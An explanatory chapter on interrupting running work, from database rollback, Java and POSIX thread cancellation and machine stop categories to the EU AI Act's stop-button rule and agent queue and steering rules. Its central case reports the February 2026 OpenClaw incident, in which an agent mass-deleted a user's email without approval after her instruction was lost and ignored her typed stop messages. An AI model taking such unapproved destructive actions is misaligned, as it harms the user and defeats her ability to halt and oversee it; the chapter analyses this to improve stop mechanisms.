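Databases can safely abort a query at almost any point because they use transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that the database either keeps as a whole (commits) or discards as a whole (rolls back). The changes are provisional until they are committed. If the 600 newsletters were rows in a PostgreSQL table and one query moved them all to an archive, cancelling it after 250 rows would leave all 600 where they started, whereas the real mailbox would stay partly sorted.

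The protection covers only what is inside the transaction. PostgreSQL lets a client send a series of queries without waiting for each to finish, so queries can queue at the server as calls do in a harness. The client divides the series into segments with a message called Sync. If a query fails, the server skips the rest of its segment and rolls that segment back, unless the client has opened a longer transaction itself. The server then continues with the next segment.

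A cancelled query ends in an error, so a cancel should have the same effect as any other error. If the four mailbox calls were queries with a Sync after each one, cancelling the archiving would leave the others to run, and Promotions would not be saved. If all four were in one segment, with a single Sync at the end, the cancel would abort the archiving, skip the other three and undo whatever the segment had changed. The client therefore has to choose which queries a cancel would affect when it sends them, before anyone knows whether there will be a cancel.

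Cutting the connection is not a reliable substitute for cancelling. PostgreSQL rolls back any open transaction when a client disconnects, but a server process that is busy changing data will probably finish the query before it detects the disconnection. If the client didn't open a transaction explicitly, the server may have committed the changes by then. A user who closes the window to stop a deletion may therefore find that it completed, whereas a cancel request might have prevented it. A few commands, such as CREATE DATABASE, can't run inside a transaction block.

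Rollback works because the database controls every copy of the provisional changes and can discard them before anyone else relies on them. Once an email is sent, another organisation's server holds a copy, and the recipient may have read it. The sender can write again to apologise or correct it, but can't undo the first email. "Undo send" buttons work by holding the message back for some seconds, while it is still what would be called a queued call for an agent.

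Rollback can make matters worse when a transaction includes an action outside the database. Suppose an agent records in a database that it has sent an invoice, emails the invoice, and receives a stop before it commits. The rollback removes the record, but the customer still has the email. The next run finds no record and sends the invoice again. It is safer to add the invoice to a list of pending emails, commit that change, and then send the email from the list. A stop that arrives before the email is sent can then remove the invoice from the list.

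## Stopping threads and machines at a safe point

A database can abort a query at almost any point because it can roll the changes back. Ordinary program memory and factory presses have no rollback, so programmers and machine designers have had to decide when a stop may take effect and what should happen if a stop request arrives at any other time.

### Why Java gave up Thread.stop

The threads of a program share its memory. If two threads change the same data at once, they can corrupt it, so a thread can lock the data first and make the others wait. Suppose account A holds 500 euros, account B holds 200, and a thread transfers 100 from A to B:

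1. The thread locks both accounts.
2. It subtracts 100 from A, which now holds 400.
3. It adds 100 to B, which now holds 300.
4. It releases the lock.

The accounts hold 700 euros in total before and after the transfer. Between steps 2 and 3 they hold only 600, but the lock keeps other threads from reading the balances in that state.

In the programming language Java, a method called Thread.stop used to let one thread end another at almost any moment. *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation*, an explanation included with Java's documentation, says that the method raised an error called ThreadDeath inside the target thread. As the error passed up through the thread's unfinished work, it released every lock the thread held. If this happened between steps 2 and 3, other threads would find 400 euros in A and 200 in B. Users got no warning that the thread had ended, and the damage might not show for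 hours or days.

Another Java method, Thread.suspend, could pause a thread at any moment and left its locks in place. If the pause fell between steps 2 and 3, no other thread could use the accounts until the transfer resumed. If the thread responsible for resuming it tried to lock the accounts first, both threads would wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock. Interrupting the transfer between the two steps is therefore a problem whether or not the lock is kept, because releasing it exposes half-changed data and keeping it can freeze the program.

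In theory, a programmer could catch the ThreadDeath error and repair the data. But the error could occur almost anywhere, so the programmer would have to study every locked section of the program. A second ThreadDeath could also interrupt the repair. Suppose the repair puts the missing 100 euros back into A, and a second stop arrives immediately afterwards. The repair has to run again, and unless it has recorded its progress, it adds another 100 and leaves A with 600.

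Java's developers have advised against using Thread.stop since 1998. According to OpenJDK's *Release Note*, they marked it for removal in version 18 of the Java Development Kit (JDK), changed it in JDK 20 so that it only produced an error, and removed it in JDK 26. Oracle's *Consolidated JDK 26 Release Notes* (2026) date that version to 17 March 2026. Thread.suspend was removed earlier, in JDK 23, according to Oracle's *Removed Tools and Components*. Safety was the main reason for dropping Thread.stop, but OpenJDK's *Terminally deprecate Thread.stop* adds that the method worked inconsistently and that the software running Java programs had to handle its errors at sensitive times.

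Code that calls Thread.stop no longer compiles. A program compiled for an older version of Java can still run on JDK 26 and fails only when it calls the method. If the program's stop button depends on Thread.stop, users may not find out that the button is broken until they press it.

### Letting the thread choose the moment

The recommended replacement is a shared variable that indicates whether the thread should keep running. The thread checks the variable regularly and finishes in an orderly way once another thread has changed it. A thread that makes many transfers would check after step 4, before starting the next transfer. The programmer has to declare the variable "volatile", because otherwise the thread may not read the new value promptly.

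A thread can't check the variable while it is waiting for input. Java's Thread.interrupt method ends the wait so that the thread can check it. If the code that receives the interruption can't stop the thread, it has to raise the interruption again, or the request is lost before it reaches code that can act on it.

Some threads don't respond to an interrupt. If one of them is waiting on a known network connection, closing the connection will usually free it, but no technique works in general. According to *Java Thread Primitive Deprecation*, a waiting thread that ignores an interrupt would have ignored Thread.stop too, so keeping Thread.stop as a last resort wouldn't help with such a thread.

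Pausing works in a similar way. The thread checks a variable at a point set in its own code, when it holds no lock that other threads need, and waits there until it is notified to resume. If a program supports both pausing and stopping, a stop request must also wake a paused thread, because the thread doesn't check whether it should stop while it is paused. An agent harness has the same problem if it checks for stop requests only between tool calls, because a paused run makes no calls.

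Whether a point is safe depends on what the programmer wants to keep whole. While the mailbox agent is archiving 600 newsletters, it can safely stop between emails if the aim is to avoid leaving one half moved, but not if the owner wants all the newsletters in one place.

### Deferred and asynchronous cancellation

POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems, supports both approaches and lets each thread choose between them. The 2008 edition, published by the IEEE (2008), gives a thread two settings. One turns cancellation on or off, and the other determines when a cancellation request may take effect:

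| Thread's settings | Effect of a cancellation request |
|---|---|
| Off | The request stays pending until the thread turns cancellation on |
| On, deferred (the default) | The request stays pending until the thread reaches a cancellation point |
| On, asynchronous | The request can take effect at any time |

A cancellation point is a call at which the thread may end. Oracle's manual for the Solaris operating system lists many, including opening or closing a file, sending or receiving a message, and sleeping. A thread can wait for a long time in several of these calls, so deferred cancellation can still be quick. According to Apache NuttX's *Cancellation Points*, a deferred request in that small operating system also wakes a thread that is waiting for a message.

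Before reaching such a point, a thread can register cleanup handlers, which are functions that run if the thread is cancelled. A typical handler releases a lock. POSIX doesn't release locks automatically, so if a thread is cancelled while holding a lock and has no handler to release it, other threads may wait for that lock forever.

A handler that only releases the lock can leave data inconsistent, as Thread.stop can. The Software Engineering Institute, which publishes rules for secure programming, gives an example in which a thread repeatedly swaps the values of two variables under asynchronous cancellation. If the cancellation lands in the middle of a swap, the handler releases the lock and the main program may find the same value in both variables. Less often, the cancellation lands after the thread has taken the lock but before it has registered the handler, and the program deadlocks.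 Deferred cancellation avoids both problems here because the thread has no cancellation point during the swap or between taking the lock and registering the handler.

Deferral still requires care, because a harmless-looking change to the code can add a cancellation point. The four steps of the bank transfer contain none, so a deferred request can't split them. But if another programmer opens a log file between steps 2 and 3 to record each transfer, a cancellation there can leave 100 euros missing, because opening a file is a cancellation point. The transfer is safer if the thread turns cancellation off before step 2 and on again after step 3.

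The handler must also be able to determine what the interrupted call had already done. POSIX, as quoted on the programming blog EWONTFIX, requires a cancelled call to have the same side effects as a call interrupted by a signal, and those effects must occur before any handler runs. The blog reports that the GNU C Library, which most Linux systems use, had a related flaw that made cancellation impossible to use safely. The blog's author was unsure whether the flaw violated the standard or exposed a weakness in it.

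The main drawback of deferral is that a request cannot stop a thread that never reaches a cancellation point. A long calculation may open no files and wait for no messages, so the request stays pending until the calculation ends. In an endless loop with no cancellation points, it stays pending forever. Programmers can add cancellation points with a function called pthread_testcancel, which checks for a pending request and acts on it. If the points are ten seconds apart, a request that arrives at a random moment waits five seconds on average and ten at most. More frequent checks shorten the wait but use more of the thread's time.

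Asynchronous cancellation is appropriate for this sort of calculation. *CANCELLATION(7)*, a manual page from OmniOS, another Unix-like system, generally discourages it because correct cleanup is so hard to guarantee at every point. The page advises programmers to limit it to code with no outside dependencies that could be left unresolved. A thread that is only adding up numbers in its own memory meets this condition, because nothing else depends on the unfinished sum. For an agent, the nearest equivalent is a tool call that only reads or calculates, although even a read can have side effects, such as marking an email as read.

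### Three ways to stop a machine

Designers of industrial machinery have a standard vocabulary for these choices. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. They differ in when the machine's actuators, the motors and other parts that move it, lose power. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only two of the three for that purpose:

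| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterwards | Allowed for an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses power at once and stops uncontrolled | Off | Yes |
| 1 | Comes to a controlled stop under power, then loses power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | Comes to a controlled stop under power | On | No |

The equipment maker Schneider Electric says the choice should depend on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. According to *Stop Categories*, an article on machine safety, the American standard NFPA 79 has the same limit for emergency stops as ISO 13850, but a Canadian standard, CSA C22.2 No. 301, also permits category 2.

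The trade magazine article *Standards and options for e-stops*, in Control Design, distinguishes "emergency stop" from "category 0", which people often treat as the same thing. An emergency stop is a safety function that a person starts with a single action, while the category describes how the machine then comes to rest. Its purposes include protecting people and limiting damage to the machine and to work in progress. An emergency stop is only a "complementary" measure because it doesn't keep anyone away from the danger, so the machine still needs guards. By the same reasoning, an agent with a good stop button still needs limits on what it may delete.

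Cutting the power immediately isn't always the safest way to stop a machine, because it can keep moving without power. Eaton, another equipment maker, describes a category 0 stop as one in which the motor comes to rest in an uncontrolled manner. Suppose a heavy drum turning 20 times a second takes a minute to stop without power, but its motor can brake it in three seconds. If it slows evenly in both cases, it makes about 600 more turns after a category 0 stop and about 30 after a controlled one, so somebody whose sleeve is caught in the drum needs the controlled stop.

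If a motor is holding up a heavy tool, the tool may fall when the power goes off, so *Stop Categories* calls for a mechanical brake or another way to hold it. Other devices need power to stay safe, such as an electromagnet carrying a steel plate. The article says category 2 is likely the best choice for these machines, but warns that the remaining power is itself a hazard. ISO 13850 doesn't allow category 2 for the emergency stop, so the machine may then need a latch or brake that holds the load without power.

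A controlled stop also has a weakness, because it needs the motor and its controls to work. If a fault in the controls triggered the stop, they may never bring the machine to rest, and a system that cuts the power only after the machine has stopped could wait indefinitely. A time limit solves this by cutting the power if the controlled stop takes too long. Eino's time limit on waiting for a safe point serves the same purpose.

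The categories apply fairly well to the mailbox agent. Killing the harness midway through archiving would be like a category 0 stop, and the mail server might still process the last request, much as the drum keeps turning. In a category 1 stop, the harness would finish moving the current newsletter, drop the queued calls and then give up its access to the mailbox. In category 2, it would stop moving mail but keep its access, which is closer to a pause than a stop. Keeping access makes it easier for the owner to resume the work, but it is dangerous if a bug or a stray message restarts the agent.

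### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special rules for "high-risk" AI systems. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*, which covers human oversight, the people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it through a stop button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

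This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, as Euronews (2025) reported, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. That proposal had no legal force, but Parliament and the member states turned it into law the following July. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

- The rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Examples of high-risk uses are analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications.
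- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have to meet the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as AI that serves as a safety component.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a system is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and the authority have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

The 2026 regulation moves AI-enabled machines out of the direct scope of Article 14 and requires the Commission to add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The machinery law will therefore set the oversight rules for an AI-controlled factory robot, along with its other safety requirements.

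A personal mailbox agent would probably not count as high-risk, because that depends mainly on what people use a system for or which product it belongs to. The 2026 regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess AI systems, but being an agent does not make a system high-risk.

The Commission's copy marks no changes to Article 14, and the article doesn't define "safe state" or "similar procedure". Suppose an agent is screening 400 job applications, and for each unsuccessful candidate it records a rejection in the employer's database and then sends an email. Someone presses stop just after it records the 150th rejection. The agent could halt immediately or send the email first, and either outcome could be called a safe state. If it halts immediately, the candidate has been rejected without being told. If it sends the email, it carries out another action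 after the stop, and the person may have pressed stop because the agent's rejections are wrong.

Article 14 also doesn't set a time limit, specify whether queued actions must be dropped, or require an acknowledgement of what the stop did. It requires the measure only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it allows the provider to leave some measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The main clause is also ambiguous because its wording is "intervene" or "interrupt". A provider might argue that a system with some other means of intervention doesn't need a stop button.

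Technical standards could fill these gaps, as IEC 60204-1 and ISO 13850 do for machines. Under the Act, a system that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and only one such standard had appeared, covering quality management at organisations that provide AI systems.

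## The OpenClaw inbox deletion of February 2026

In February 2026, the agent OpenClaw kept deleting Summer Yue's email while she typed three messages telling it not to. Yue was director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she worked on making AI systems do what people intend. A person who runs an agent through a chat app may have only a text box, and the harness then has to recognise a stop request from its wording, whereas a machine's emergency stop is a button that requires no interpretation of language.

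### What happened to the inbox

Yue described the incident in posts on X on 23 February, which Willison (2026) reproduces with a description of the main screenshot. She was running OpenClaw on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from some of her accounts when she asked it to check another inbox. She asked for suggestions about what to archive or delete and ended her message with "don't action until I tell you to".

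This had worked for weeks on what Yue called her toy inbox. The real inbox was much larger and filled the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. That triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a shorter summary. Yue wrote that the compaction lost her original instruction. The agent then began deleting mail without asking. In a comment in one of its commands, it described a "nuclear option", which was to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" apart from messages on a keep list. Another comment read "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

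Yue was watching from her phone. The screenshot shows what she sent:

- 6:00 PM: a question about what was going on and what the agent was doing
- 6:01 PM: "Do not do that"
- 6:02 PM: "Stop don't do anything"
- 6:03 PM: "STOP OPENCLAW"

The commands kept coming, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes by hand. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes the agent as telling her afterwards, "I violated it. You're right to be upset." The reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a model generates such an answer from the conversation, which by then included Yue's complaint.

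*Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an entry in the OECD's incident database, has a summary marked as AI-generated that puts the loss at hundreds of emails. If the commands did what their comments described, the emails went to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover them.

The account rests on Yue's own posts. PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that none of it was real, since it seemed strange that she never tried the word "stop" on its own. But OpenClaw's code at the time would have treated all three of her messages as ordinary conversation, which makes the story believable.

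### The lost instruction

The deletions began because an instruction disappeared and continued because three stop messages had no effect. These are separate failures. Even if a stop had worked at 6:01, the agent would still have deleted some mail without approval. Yue might have had nothing to stop that evening if the instruction had survived, but her stop messages would still have failed the next time she needed them.

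Yue called the first failure a rookie mistake and said her success with the toy inbox had made her overconfident. Readers pointed out to Tom's Hardware that she had given the instruction only in the chat, where compaction was likely to remove it eventually. After the incident, the agent added her rule to OpenClaw's memory file, whose contents effectively survive compaction.

Saving the rule in a file makes it last longer, but it still works only if the model follows it. A harness that blocks any deletion the user hasn't approved would enforce the rule even if it were no longer in the model's context.

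### Why the messages did not abort the run

OpenClaw users could abort the current run from the chat by sending `/stop` as a message by itself. This also cleared the messages queued for that session and stopped any sub-agents (helper agents) that the run had started. The plain words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt" had the same effect.

OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a later code change that extended this list, shows how the earlier version worked. The program removed any spaces around the message, converted it to lower case and checked whether the result was identical to an entry on the list. "STOP" therefore worked, but "stop!" did not. After these changes, Yue's messages read "do not do that", "stop don't do anything" and "stop openclaw", none of which was on the list. Two of them contain the word "stop", but the program didn't search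 for listed words within a message.

A message that failed this test went into the queue. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation in a project derived from it, lists "collect" as the default setting in January. Under this setting, messages that arrive during a run wait until the run ends, and the model then receives them together. Yue's three messages would have reached the model in one batch after the deletions were over. According to the documentation, the typing indicator appears as soon as a message enters the queue, if the chat app supports it, so a user could see what looks like a reply in progress while the message was still waiting.

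This explanation is an inference from the code and documentation. Yue's version and queue setting are unknown, and OpenClaw's developers didn't mention the incident in their notes on the fix. If Yue had changed the setting so that new messages went into the active run, the model may have read them and carried on deleting. Yue more likely had the default setting, because OpenClaw didn't make the other one the default until release 2026.4.29, according to the OpenClaw Newsletter (2026). Willison's description of the screenshot also mentions further commands but no answer to Yue's question at 6:00, as one would expect if the model had not received it.

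The documentation describes `/stop` as aborting a run "out-of-band", although the user types it into the same box as everything else. It overtakes the queue because the harness checks for it before treating a message as conversation. OpenClaw's six plain words had no marker like the byte that identifies a Telnet command, so the harness could distinguish them from conversation only by requiring an exact match.

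### One "stop" for each task

In a reply to Yue on X, which PC Gamer reprinted, one user said that the word "stop" alone would have aborted whatever the agent was doing, and added, "Say 'stop' multiple times if there's multiple tasks queued."

The first part agrees with the code, but the second part conflicts with OpenClaw's documentation, in which a single stop also clears the messages queued for that session. The second part could be right for tasks in different sessions, since each session has its own queue.

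If each "stop" ended only one task, it would protect a mailbox poorly. Suppose the archiving, the deletion of Promotions and the other two jobs were separate tasks. The first "stop" would end the archiving, and the deletion would start while the owner was typing the second. The owner would also need to know how many tasks were waiting, and one "stop" too many could end something they had just asked for.

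Even if OpenClaw had recognised "stop", the deletions of Yue's mail might not have ended immediately. The comment about looping suggests that one command could contain many deletions. OpenClaw's *FAQ* also describes a separate procedure for ending background processes the agent has started, which suggests that a plain "stop" may leave them running.

### What the February release changed

On 25 February the OpenClaw Newsletter listed a fix, release 2026.2.24, in the same issue as the news about Yue's inbox. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the new version recognised more English stop phrases, ignored punctuation at the end of a message and added stop words in other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic. The whole message still had to match an entry on the list of stop phrases.

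| Whole message | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| stop! | Conversation | Aborts the run |
| Do not do that | Conversation | Aborts the run |
| Stop don't do anything | Conversation | Aborts the run |
| STOP OPENCLAW | Conversation | Aborts the run |
| Stop it | Conversation | Conversation |
| Stop deleting my email | Conversation | Conversation |

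The developers almost certainly had Yue's messages in mind, since all three are now stop phrases and the release notes use `STOP OPENCLAW!!!` as an example. The code change included an automated test to check that "Do not do that" did not abort a run, but by the time of the release, the phrase did.

The same code change reversed a rule in one of the project's tests, which had required OpenClaw to treat "stop please" as conversation. The developers had therefore considered at least one longer way of saying stop before the incident and chosen to exclude it.

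The fix also handles apostrophes. Phones often insert a curly apostrophe, which a computer treats as a different character from the straight one on most keyboards. The new code converts one to the other before comparing the message with the list. Without that step, "Stop don't do anything" typed on a phone could fail to match even if the phrase was on the list.

### Missed stops and false stops

A longer list reduces missed stops, but people can phrase a stop in more ways than any list will hold. The English phrases in the FAQ still don't include "stop it" or "cancel", and "stop stop stop" doesn't match either. Adding detail can make a message clearer to a person but prevent the harness from recognising it, as happened when Yue added the agent's name.

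The harness could instead abort whenever a message contains the word "stop". This would catch all of those except "cancel", and two of Yue's three messages, but it would also cause false stops. "Stop deleting receipts but carry on with the rest" is a redirect, "don't stop" is the opposite of a stop, and "add the bus stop to my calendar" is a new task. A false stop ends the run, clears the queue and may leave a running call half finished.

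Even exact matching can cause false stops. People often send "wait" alone, then a second message with a correction, such as "the March invoices can stay". They usually want a pause, but OpenClaw stopped the run entirely. The February code change kept "wait" on the list. It also ignored punctuation, so "wait...", which OpenClaw had previously treated as ordinary conversation, now aborted a run too.

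By autumn 2026, OpenClaw had removed "wait" from the list in the FAQ and added "halt". Its documentation doesn't explain the change. If a user who learned to use "wait" in February still relies on it, OpenClaw now treats it as an ordinary message. Under the current default, the message is added to the active run before the next model request, and the model's response determines whether anything stops.

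Stop buttons avoid the problem of wording, but users can press them by accident. The OpenClaw Newsletter describes this problem in OpenClaw's web interface on phones, where the Stop button appeared in the same place as the Send button. A user typing the next request during a run could easily tap Stop by mistake. The proposed fix was to keep the user's unsent text after such a tap.

How certain the harness should be before it aborts depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that a message is meant as a stop, *M* the cost of missing a real stop and *F* the cost of a false one. Aborting is better on average when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as

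*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose that restarting a run after a false stop takes two minutes, and that restoring mail after a missed stop takes an hour. The harness should abort if the probability that a message is a stop request is above 2/62, or about 3 per cent. "Stop deleting my email" is far more likely than that to be a stop request, yet OpenClaw would treat it as conversation. If the agent is only summarising articles and a missed stop wastes half a minute, the threshold rises to 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. A fixed list of phrases can't reflect this difference because it applies the same test to both tasks.

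The harness also compares each message with the list separately, without considering earlier ones. Yue sent three objections in three minutes, the last in capitals, while the agent ran one deletion command after another. Anyone reading the conversation would have become more certain with each message that she wanted the agent to stop, but the harness got the same result every time.

If a message might be a stop request, a harness could pause the run and ask the user what they meant, instead of aborting or carrying on. After a false alarm, the user would only need to send a short reply to resume the run, so the harness could act on much weaker evidence than an abort would require. At 6:01, "Do not do that" would have been enough to hold back the next deletion command, even though the phrase was not on the list.

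## Messages sent during a run: which queued calls they skip

OpenClaw recognises only a short list of stop phrases, so it treats most of what a person types during a run as an ordinary message. Such a message can still prevent a queued call if the harness shows it to the model before starting that call. OpenClaw changed its rule for this at least twice in 2026. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and LangChain's LangGraph have different rules.

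### One product, three rules

The rule applies in OpenClaw's "steer" mode, which puts a new message into the active run instead of holding it until the run ends. In the documentation of 3 January 2026, preserved in OpenSkyNet's copy, a steered message cancelled pending tool calls "after the next tool boundary", which presumably means once the running call had finished. By May, and still in June, OpenClaw ran every call in the model's reply before it checked for messages. By November, it was checking between calls again, although it always starts the first call in a reply and never skips calls that it runs in parallel.

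Suppose the mailbox agent's reply contains four calls. A archives the newsletters, B unsubscribes from nine mailing lists, C deletes everything in Promotions, and D deletes all mail older than five years. While B is running, the owner types "leave Promotions alone, my receipts are in there".

| Rule | If the calls run one after another | If all four start together |
|---|---|---|
| January, in steer mode | A and B run, C and D don't | All four run |
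| May | All four run | All four run |
| November | A and B run, C and D don't | All four run |

The January documentation doesn't mention parallel calls. But its rule covers only pending calls, and none is pending once all four have started.

In January the owner would also have had to turn steering on. The default at the time was to hold messages until the run ended, as probably happened to Summer Yue's messages in February. Under that default, all four calls would have run in either case.

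OpenClaw justified the May rule by saying that it kept each tool result paired with the reply that had requested it. But a harness can provide a result without running the call. OpenClaw now gives each skipped call the result "Skipped to process an incoming message." So under the May rule, OpenClaw ran calls that the person might have wanted to prevent, though it could have kept the pairing without running them.

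### Why the first call always starts

OpenClaw now treats the calls in one reply as "a committed plan until one of them starts executing". When calls run one after another, the procedure is:

1. OpenClaw starts A without checking for messages.
2. When A has finished, it checks for messages before starting B, and later before C and D. It checks again after validating each call and running any checks the operator has added, so a message that arrives during these preparations still counts.
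3. If it finds a message, it skips every call that hasn't started.
4. It adds the message after the results of all four calls, real and substitute, and sends everything to the model.

The stated purpose of the exception is to avoid discarding a new plan before any of it has run. OpenClaw doesn't explain the harm in that, but a likely problem is that an agent receiving frequent messages would never get anything done. Suppose the model takes 20 seconds to write each reply and a new message arrives every 15 seconds. A message would be waiting whenever a reply was ready, so without the exception OpenClaw would discard every plan. With it, at least one call from each reply runs, and the four mailbox calls take four replies. People rarely send messages at that rate, but a group of helper agents might.

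The drawback is that a message can't prevent the first call, even if it arrives before that call starts. Suppose the model's next reply contains only a call to delete the Promotions folder, and the owner's message arrives while the model is still writing it. OpenClaw deletes the folder and then shows the model the message. An agent that requests one call at a time has no others to skip, so the November rule protects it no better than the May rule did.

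OpenClaw also starts B without checking for messages if a policy blocks A, because a blocked call doesn't count as started and B becomes the first call.

The exception for parallel calls also covers some that haven't started. If a reply contains a single call, A, followed by a parallel group of B, C and D, and the message arrives while A is running, OpenClaw still starts all three calls in the group. This does little harm in a harness like Anthropic's toolkit, which runs only read-only tools in parallel. But if a harness runs deletions in parallel, a steered message can't prevent any of them.

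### After a skip, the model decides

The substitute result records that the call did not run, and the model then has to work out what the owner still wants. In the example, it should drop C and request D again, because the owner objected only to the deletion of Promotions. But it could fail to request D again, or it could misunderstand the message and request C again, since skipping a call doesn't forbid the action.

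OpenClaw also skips calls when the message has nothing to do with them. If the owner types "also flag unpaid bills" during B, OpenClaw skips C and D, and the model has to request them again in another reply. OpenClaw can't make an exception for such additions because it skips the calls without first interpreting the message.

These rules explain why OpenClaw warns that a typed request to stop doesn't confirm that work has stopped. Suppose the owner types "that's enough, leave my mail alone" during B, which isn't a listed stop phrase. If the calls run one after another, OpenClaw skips C and D, and the model will probably end the run, though it could request more calls. If they run in parallel, all four finish first. If steering is off, the run continues to its end, including any calls the model requests in later replies. The owner sees the message in the chat in all three cases, but OpenClaw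 cautions that a visible message may not have reached the running agent.

Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu reports a similar problem with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, in *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*. The user typed "please stop previous process" while a command was running, but Antigravity held the message and displayed "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". The user also could not find a working stop button. A forum reply recommended restarting the application or waiting for a 30-second timeout.

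According to OpenClaw, its stop command for a whole session first cancels the waiting messages that the requester has authority over, then aborts the active runs. If it aborted the runs first, the session would be free to start on the next waiting message, and the person who pressed stop would see the agent begin something new.

### The four queue modes

The user or operator chooses what an ordinary message does during a run. In January there were five modes, one of which steered the run and also kept the message for later. OpenClaw had reduced them to four by the middle of the year:

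| Mode | Running call | Queued calls | When the model reads the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer (the default) | Finishes | OpenClaw skips them, with the exceptions above | Before its next decision in the same run |
| Followup | Finishes | All run | In a run of its own, after the current one |
| Collect | Finishes | All run | After the current run, together with other waiting messages |
| Interrupt | OpenClaw aborts it with the run | Never start | At the start of a new run |

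Followup mode suits additions such as the unpaid bills, because the agent keeps tidying. Interrupt mode suits a person who changes their mind about the whole task, but it applies to every ordinary message, so a question about progress would also end the run. In any mode, a user can type `/steer` before a single message, and OpenClaw will try to put that message into the active run.

Collect mode combines messages from some chat apps, but it gives each message from Discord or Telegram its own run, as followup mode does. If somebody sends three corrections through Telegram, the agent may act on the first before reading the third.

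OpenClaw also limits the waiting list, by default to 20 messages per session. When the list is full, OpenClaw drops the oldest messages and keeps short summaries of them. An operator can set it to drop them without a summary or to refuse the newest message instead. Refusing the newest message is risky if it is a correction, since the list is most likely to be full when the agent has fallen behind. TCP avoids this problem by letting urgent notices past a full buffer.

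OpenClaw also limits priority between runs. New urgent work, which it calls foreground, can go ahead of ordinary work that has waited less than 15 seconds and background work that has waited less than 30 seconds. This limit prevents the indefinite wait that was possible in Microsoft's two-connection example. Foreground work never interrupts a run that has already started.

### Send now

Under the steering rule, the running call always finishes, even if it takes ten minutes. OpenClaw's web interface therefore shows a "Send now" link under a waiting message. According to OpenClaw, clicking it interrupts the running tools that support interruption but leaves the run going. Each interrupted tool gets a result recording that the user interrupted it, and the model then reads the message. That result differs from the one for a skipped call because an interrupted tool may have done part of its work.

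Clicking "Send now" affects only the run that was active when the message arrived, so it avoids PostgreSQL's late-cancel problem. Clicking again doesn't deliver the message twice or interrupt anything the agent starts later.

Many tools don't support it:

- For an ordinary command on the local machine, OpenClaw waits until it has cleaned up the process before it delivers the message.
- If the agent is only waiting for a background command, Send now ends the wait. The command keeps running, and the result tells the model how to check on it or stop it.
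- The link doesn't appear for commands that the agent deliberately started in the background, or for those on connected devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes.
- It doesn't work for Code Mode, in which one call combines several tools, or for native and remote backends, which do the work outside OpenClaw's built-in runtime.

When OpenClaw can't interrupt the tool, it shows "Steering…" in place of the link, with an explanation on hover. The message waits until the tool finishes, because the built-in runtime sets no deadline. The user can withdraw the message before delivery begins.

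### Updates and other people

OpenClaw can skip queued calls even when the owner has typed nothing, because it also applies the steering rule to internal updates, including the reports that sub-agents send when they finish. Suppose a sub-agent has been searching the mailbox for unpaid bills and reports back during B. OpenClaw skips C and D so that the main agent can read the report first. The interface labels both calls "Skipped", but the report may not appear in the chat, so the owner may not see why they were skipped.

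Skipping the queued calls makes sense if the sub-agent's report changes the plan, for example because the sub-agent found bills in the folder that C was about to delete. If the report doesn't change the plan, the model has to request the same calls again. With many sub-agents, this could happen after almost every call, which would make each task slower and more expensive.

In a shared chat, one person's message can also make the agent skip calls queued in another person's run. By default, if Bob writes while the agent is working for Alice, his message joins her run. The run keeps Alice's permissions, so Bob can influence actions he isn't permitted to carry out himself, as OpenClaw acknowledges. An operator can turn this off, and Bob's message then waits for a run under his own permissions. Stop commands have separate authorisation rules, so someone who can steer a run may not be able to stop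 it.

### Codex, Claude Code and LangGraph compared

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has rules for new input that arrives before a run finishes.

| Product and action | Running call | Queued calls |
|---|---|---|
| Codex: steer | Continues | Apparently run first |
| Codex: interrupt | Codex requests cancellation | Should not start, because the turn ends |
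| Claude Code: Enter | Finishes | Apparently run first |
| Claude Code: Ctrl+Enter | Continues in the background if it can, otherwise Claude Code interrupts it | Not specified |
| Claude Code: Escape | Claude Code cancels it | Should not start, because the turn ends |
| LangGraph: enqueue or reject | Finishes | All run |
| LangGraph: interrupt or rollback | May remain incomplete | Should not start, because the run halts |

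"Apparently" and "should" mark inferences, which are needed because these products' documentation mostly describes what happens to whole turns or running calls. OpenClaw's documentation is unusual in including a rule for calls the model has requested but the harness hasn't started.

### Steering and interrupting in Codex

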